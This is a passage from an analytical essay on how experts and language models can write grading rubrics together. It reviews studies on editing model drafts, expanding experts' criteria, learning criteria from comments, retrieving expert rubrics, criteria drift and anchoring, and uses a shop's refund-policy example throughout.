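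The method doesn't prioritise such failures either. The quality judge assesses how serious a failure is, but not how likely it is. Few answers would place Paris in Asia, so the criterion about this will rarely change a grade, though it could still be useful in training. An obvious improvement would be to estimate how common and how serious each confirmed failure is before deciding whether to repair it.

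RubricArmor also attacks one prompt at a time, so it varies only the answers to that prompt. For the refund policy, the attacker had to invent the situation as well as the decision, which required knowing that drivers sometimes leave parcels in the wrong street. Stress tests of AI developers' policies do invent situations, but they look for clashes between values rather than expensive mistakes. The shop could instead give the attacker last year's complaints and ask for the worst decision the draft policy would allow in each case.

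## Does a person working with a model write a better specification than either alone?

A file of complaints gives a model facts that it can't work out for itself. The shop's manager knows more than the file contains, such as which carriers lose parcels and which mistakes drive customers away. There are four main ways to get that knowledge into a specification:

| Method | In the refund example |
|---|---|
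| The model drafts and the expert edits | The manager corrects the model's twelve criteria |
| The expert names the main concerns and the model expands them | The manager writes "missing parcels" and the model adds the details |
| The model infers criteria from the expert's comments | The model reads the notes the manager left on old replies |
| The model retrieves experts' rubrics for similar tasks | The model starts from rubrics that other managers wrote for similar complaints |

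Most studies of these methods compare the specification a person and a model write together to one a model writes alone. They rarely include an expert working alone, so it is much less clear whether the pair does better than the expert.

### Editing a model's draft

The most direct evidence comes from a Google study, *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025). It examined rubrics for judging patches, which are code changes meant to fix a bug. Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, drafted a rubric for each of 50 bugs from the bug report and a known correct fix. One developer then edited the draft and another checked the edits.

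The developers changed 44 of the 50 draft rubrics. They deleted material from 39, reworded parts of 14 and added something to only 3. In 31, they removed requirements that a correct fix didn't need, such as extra tests or comments. In 10, they loosened criteria that matched the known fix so closely that other good fixes would have failed.

A judge model then used both versions to grade 115 patches, of which human raters had found 44 valid. The counts here follow from the published rates:

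| Rubric | Valid patches accepted, of 44 | Invalid patches accepted, of 71 | Kappa with the human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's draft | 29 | 19 | 0.38 |
| Edited draft | 41 | 22 | 0.57 |

Editing led the judge to accept twelve more valid patches, but also three more invalid ones. The share of accepted patches that were valid rose from 60 to 65 per cent only because the judge accepted so many more valid ones. Shi and colleagues believe the rise shows that the edits also stopped the judge from accepting invalid patches, but the judge accepted more of those too. If an invalid patch can leave a security hole, the three extra mistakes could outweigh the benefit of the twelve valid patches.

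The human raters also used the edited rubrics to reach their verdicts, which gave the edited version an advantage. Nobody wrote rubrics from scratch for the same bugs, and the researchers didn't measure whether editing saved time.

In a preliminary study, graders agreed more when they shared a rubric. Three developers each wrote their own rubrics for five bugs and judged 52 patches, with a kappa of only 0.31. When two of them used the same person's rubric, their kappa was between 0.53 and 0.84.

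Agreement alone is a poor goal, though. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model clarified rubrics without seeing any human grades. Judge models then agreed more with each other but no more with people.

### Clinicians and students

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had 20 clinicians write rubrics for 823 medical cases. Each case had one rubric from each of two clinicians and a third from OpenAI's o3, now an old model. The rubrics were used to grade notes that an AI system had written for patients' records. For each of seven versions of the system, the researchers ranked ten notes per case with each rubric and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation.

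| Versions of the note-taking system | Two clinicians' rubrics, tau | A clinician's and o3's, tau |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

At first, clinicians' rubrics agreed more with each other than with o3's. By the end, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did. Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to the notes having improved and become harder to rank, and partly to o3 writing better rubrics. The second explanation is doubtful, because o3 wrote only one rubric per case and the researchers seem to have reused it for all seven versions. Perhaps the newer notes no longer had the faults that clinicians penalised and o3's rubrics missed.

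A clinician took about 18 minutes to write a rubric, at a cost of 29.50 dollars, compared with 2 cents for a rubric from o3. The importance of that difference depends on how often people will use the specification. For the shop's refund policy, 30 dollars of the manager's time is trivial next to the 16,000 dollars a year that one clause earns. But writing a separate expert rubric for each of the 12,500 medical prompts in Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs would take about 3,700 hours and cost about 370,000 dollars.

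The clinicians could start with an empty rubric or a pre-filled one. Shah and colleagues don't report a comparison of the two, which would have tested whether a draft helps. They also work with or for the company that makes the note-taking system, and that company paid for the clinicians' work.

A model's draft can still leave people with a lot of work. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 drafted the rubrics and six experts revised them in two rounds. The rubrics still took about 150 hours of human work.

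*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) tested a model as a reviewer in a randomised experiment. Thirty-six students each wrote two rubrics, one for social media advertisements and one for student speeches. GPT-4.1 gave one group general comments and another group scores for three qualities of a good rubric, such as how clearly it distinguished between levels of performance. The third group got the same scores with explanations and suggested revisions.

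The last group's rubrics averaged 86.3 out of 100, compared with 79.7 with scores alone and 78.4 with general comments. The groups did not differ reliably in how long they took. However, a model gave the final marks on the same three qualities, so the last group had the most help with the test. Its lead was similar when a model marked the rubrics without that list of qualities, but human experts checked the marking only for essays. Every group worked with a model, and nobody counted missing criteria.

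### Expanding an expert's list

In RubricBench, the method that started from broad human criteria recovered the largest share of the experts' criteria. This suggests that a short list of human concerns can help a model identify more of the criteria experts would choose.

Expanding criteria that are already precise can also make them worse. Experts wrote the criteria for *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants. When a model rewrote them with extra qualifiers and examples, agreement between the judge model and people fell by 15 to 20 per cent. Short, relevant examples, such as the name of a policy the answer should cite, improved agreement.

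Suppose the manager writes "Open a search with the carrier", and a model expands this to "Take appropriate steps to resolve the delivery issue, such as contacting the carrier or reassuring the customer". The longer criterion would accept a reply that reassures the customer without contacting the carrier. It is safer to ask the model for criteria the manager hasn't written and leave the existing ones unchanged.

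### Learning from an expert's comments

Experts often find it easier to comment on a bad draft than to list their standards. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, described a method in May for turning such comments into a rubric:

1. A model reads comments attached to particular passages and writes an initial rubric. Each criterion specifies when it applies, what concern to raise and how it differs from similar criteria, with examples.
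2. Using the rubric, a model predicts what the expert would write about a passage and names the criteria it used.
3. A judge model compares the prediction with the actual comment.
4. A model revises the rubric, using the record of which criteria led to good and bad predictions.

After ten rounds, the researchers keep the version that works best on documents not used in the revision. The main experiments used Gemini 3.1 Pro throughout.

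For six subjects with an existing reference rubric, the judge rated recall and precision from 0 to 10 as overall impressions, not as shares of matching criteria. Average recall rose from 8.07 for the initial rubric to 9.24 for the refined one, while precision fell from 7.99 to 7.80. More than half of the total gain in recall came from health, where recall rose from 3.0 to 6.8.

These scores are high partly because a model used the reference rubrics to write the comments for these six subjects. The results show that the method can recover a rubric from comments based on it, but a real expert's comments may reveal much less.

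The researchers also tested the method on one reviewer's real comments on research proposals. They had no reference rubric, so they measured how well a model could predict the comments. The score was 3.00 out of 10 without a rubric and 3.42 with the refined one. Repeated runs typically varied by 0.3 to 0.6 points, so this gain could be noise. On real comments about essays, the score rose more convincingly, from 7.98 to 8.71.

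Comments mostly record faults that appeared in somebody's draft. If staff had handled every missing-parcel case in the file correctly, the manager would probably have left no comment about those cases. The model would then have no reason to write the rule that a new employee needs.

### Borrowing experts' rubrics

A model can also use rubrics that experts wrote for other tasks. In March 2026, *RubricRAG* tested this on 300 questions from HealthBench. For each question, the system found 20 similar ones and showed their physician-written rubrics to Qwen3-14B, a small model, as examples. The table shows how closely Qwen3-14B's rubrics matched the physicians' on a scale from 0 to 1. The wording score counts shared words, and a judge model rated similarity of meaning.

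| How the model wrote the rubric | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 0.231 | 0.521 |
| With random expert rubrics as examples | 0.293 | 0.548 |
| With expert rubrics for similar questions | 0.331 | 0.567 |
| After training on expert rubrics | 0.311 | 0.481 |

Retrieval helped only modestly, and part of the gain came from skipping the reasoning step, which the model did in the third row but not in the first two. When the model reasoned before writing, its score for meaning was 0.558 with retrieved examples, only slightly above the 0.548 with random ones. Most of the benefit of examples may come from seeing what an expert rubric looks like.

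Training the model on expert rubrics brought its rubrics closer to the physicians' in wording but moved them further away in meaning. The model apparently learned the physicians' phrasing better than their medical judgement. An editor could easily overrate such a rubric because its professional style is familiar.

One question in the benchmark is from a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgical unit. The model wrote general criteria about urgency and transfer from the question alone. It added criteria about preparing for transport and monitoring the mother and baby when it had retrieved examples. Neither version mentions a prolapsed umbilical cord, a rare emergency that the physicians' rubric covers with advice to raise the hips and not push the cord back in.

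One criterion in the physicians' rubric rewards advice to use light pressure when labour is prolonged, and another seems to penalise the same advice. A model could help an expert by looking for such contradictions, much as Claude Opus 5 did with OpenAI's Model Spec.

### Criteria that change during grading

All these methods assume that experts know what they want, even if they haven't written it down. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people also work out their criteria as they grade, and called this criteria drift.

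In one study, nine people who build products with language models used a tool called EvalGen, most of them to check how well a model had extracted names from 100 tweets. GPT-4 suggested criteria, and the participants edited them and graded some of the outputs they were checking. Eight of the nine were pleased with how well the suggestions matched what they wanted.

Then they started grading and changed their minds. Some wanted new criteria after seeing a kind of mistake they hadn't expected. Others reinterpreted the criteria they had. One participant, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," began to wonder whether the model could return "Nike" when the tweet contained "#Nike", a question the criterion about hashtags had left open.

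Two people graded a few outputs before choosing any criteria, and both found this useful. Another regretted not doing so and thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to settle all the criteria before grading. That is a strong claim to base on nine people, mostly doing the same task. Someone who had seen the mistakes before could have written some of the missing criteria in advance. But the study does show why a list of criteria may be incomplete even when its author is satisfied that it is finished.

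Drift can also lower standards. Two participants first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then required this of only most names after seeing the model's output. That may have been sensible, or they may have got used to the mistakes. A manager who reads twenty replies refusing to refund missing parcels could start to see refusal as normal.

Later work has found similar revisions in other settings. In a small follow-up study, Bai and colleagues had six people write a rubric, apply it to a text and then revise it. The participants averaged about two rounds of revision. One realised that a criterion for organisation was also penalising grammar, and narrowed it. Another found it exhausting to judge the rubric and the text at the same time. Rezaei and colleagues saw something similar in training, where a model added criteria to human-written rubrics as new errors appeared.

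These studies confirm that criteria change with use, but they don't show whether the later criteria lead to better decisions. Grading a few ordinary examples also does little to help people specify rare cases, because a small random sample will usually contain none.

### Does a fluent draft anchor the editor?

People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. If an expert editing a model's draft anchors on it, they may approve a final specification that still has the draft's gaps.

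In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label the themes in conversations about health and city life. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, both now old models. They often adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the overall results. They felt more confident but weren't any faster. On one set of conversations, workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate them.

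The models' scores went up when the researchers used the assisted labels to grade them. Similarly, if an expert edits a model's draft rubric and researchers then use the edited version as the standard, the draft could look more complete than it was.

The task closest to writing a rubric comes from a study by Choi and colleagues (2024), cited by Schroeder and colleagues, in which analysts listed the topics in a set of texts. Analysts who had seen a model's list produced different lists from those who hadn't. This result is more worrying for edge cases, because a missing topic is harder to notice than a wrong label.

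Experts may also edit fluent text less. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and Lee, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which people with relevant expertise were asked to improve abstracts of scientific papers. When they didn't know who had written an abstract, they made fewer changes to AI-written ones than to human-written ones, often because the AI's text seemed more readable. The AI-written abstracts may have been better and needed fewer edits, so the result doesn't prove anchoring.

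Experts who start from an AI's draft can still add their own ideas. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study on climate change, experts kept most of the sentences an AI had drafted, but the final text was longer and most of its sentences were new.

At Google, by contrast, the developers added something to only 3 of 50 drafts. Perhaps the drafts were nearly complete, since the model had seen a correct fix for each bug. The developers may also have found it easier to see what was wrong than what was missing. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking half of the developers to list the requirements before opening the draft.

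### Who should do what

Many papers recommend having experts review model-written rubrics, but a recommendation doesn't show that the review helps. *Rubricon* promises "enormous time-savings" from this without timing anyone. Qi and colleagues suggest it because human and model-written rubrics tend to have different faults, but they didn't test the combination. Shah and colleagues recommend mixing clinicians' rubrics with cheap model-written ones and leave the best proportions to future research.

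The evidence favours letting the expert go first. Before seeing a model's draft, the expert should write down the cases they know about where a mistake would be serious, and the right decision in each. This protects against anchoring on the draft and gives the expert something to check later changes against. The model can then suggest further criteria, ideally after reading experts' rubrics for similar tasks. The expert deletes the criteria that aren't needed, grades some real answers and revises the criteria again.

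Some evidence supports each step, but nobody has tested the whole sequence against an expert working alone. The order is similar to the one in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, where annotators write their own criteria before they see the automated rubric.

In the refund example, the manager forgot the rule about gifts and the model missed the rule about parcels marked as delivered. If the manager starts with the model's twelve criteria, they can easily delete the seven about tone and clarity, but they will have trouble noticing that the parcel rule is missing. If the manager lists the costly cases first, that list includes the parcel rule, and the model then adds the one about gifts.

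None of these studies directly measures how well the resulting specifications handle rare, serious cases. Shah and colleagues come closest, because they recorded how serious each medical case was, though serious cases aren't necessarily rare. Only 4.4 per cent of the 823 cases, or about 36, were in the most serious group, and they didn't report results for that group separately.

A direct test would start with a list of unusual cases from real records, with the financial cost of a wrong decision in each. Experts working alone, models working alone and experts editing a model's draft would write specifications for the same task without seeing the list. A fourth group, also made up of experts, would write down their main concerns before seeing and editing the draft. Researchers could then count how many cases each specification handled correctly and add up the cost of the mistakes.
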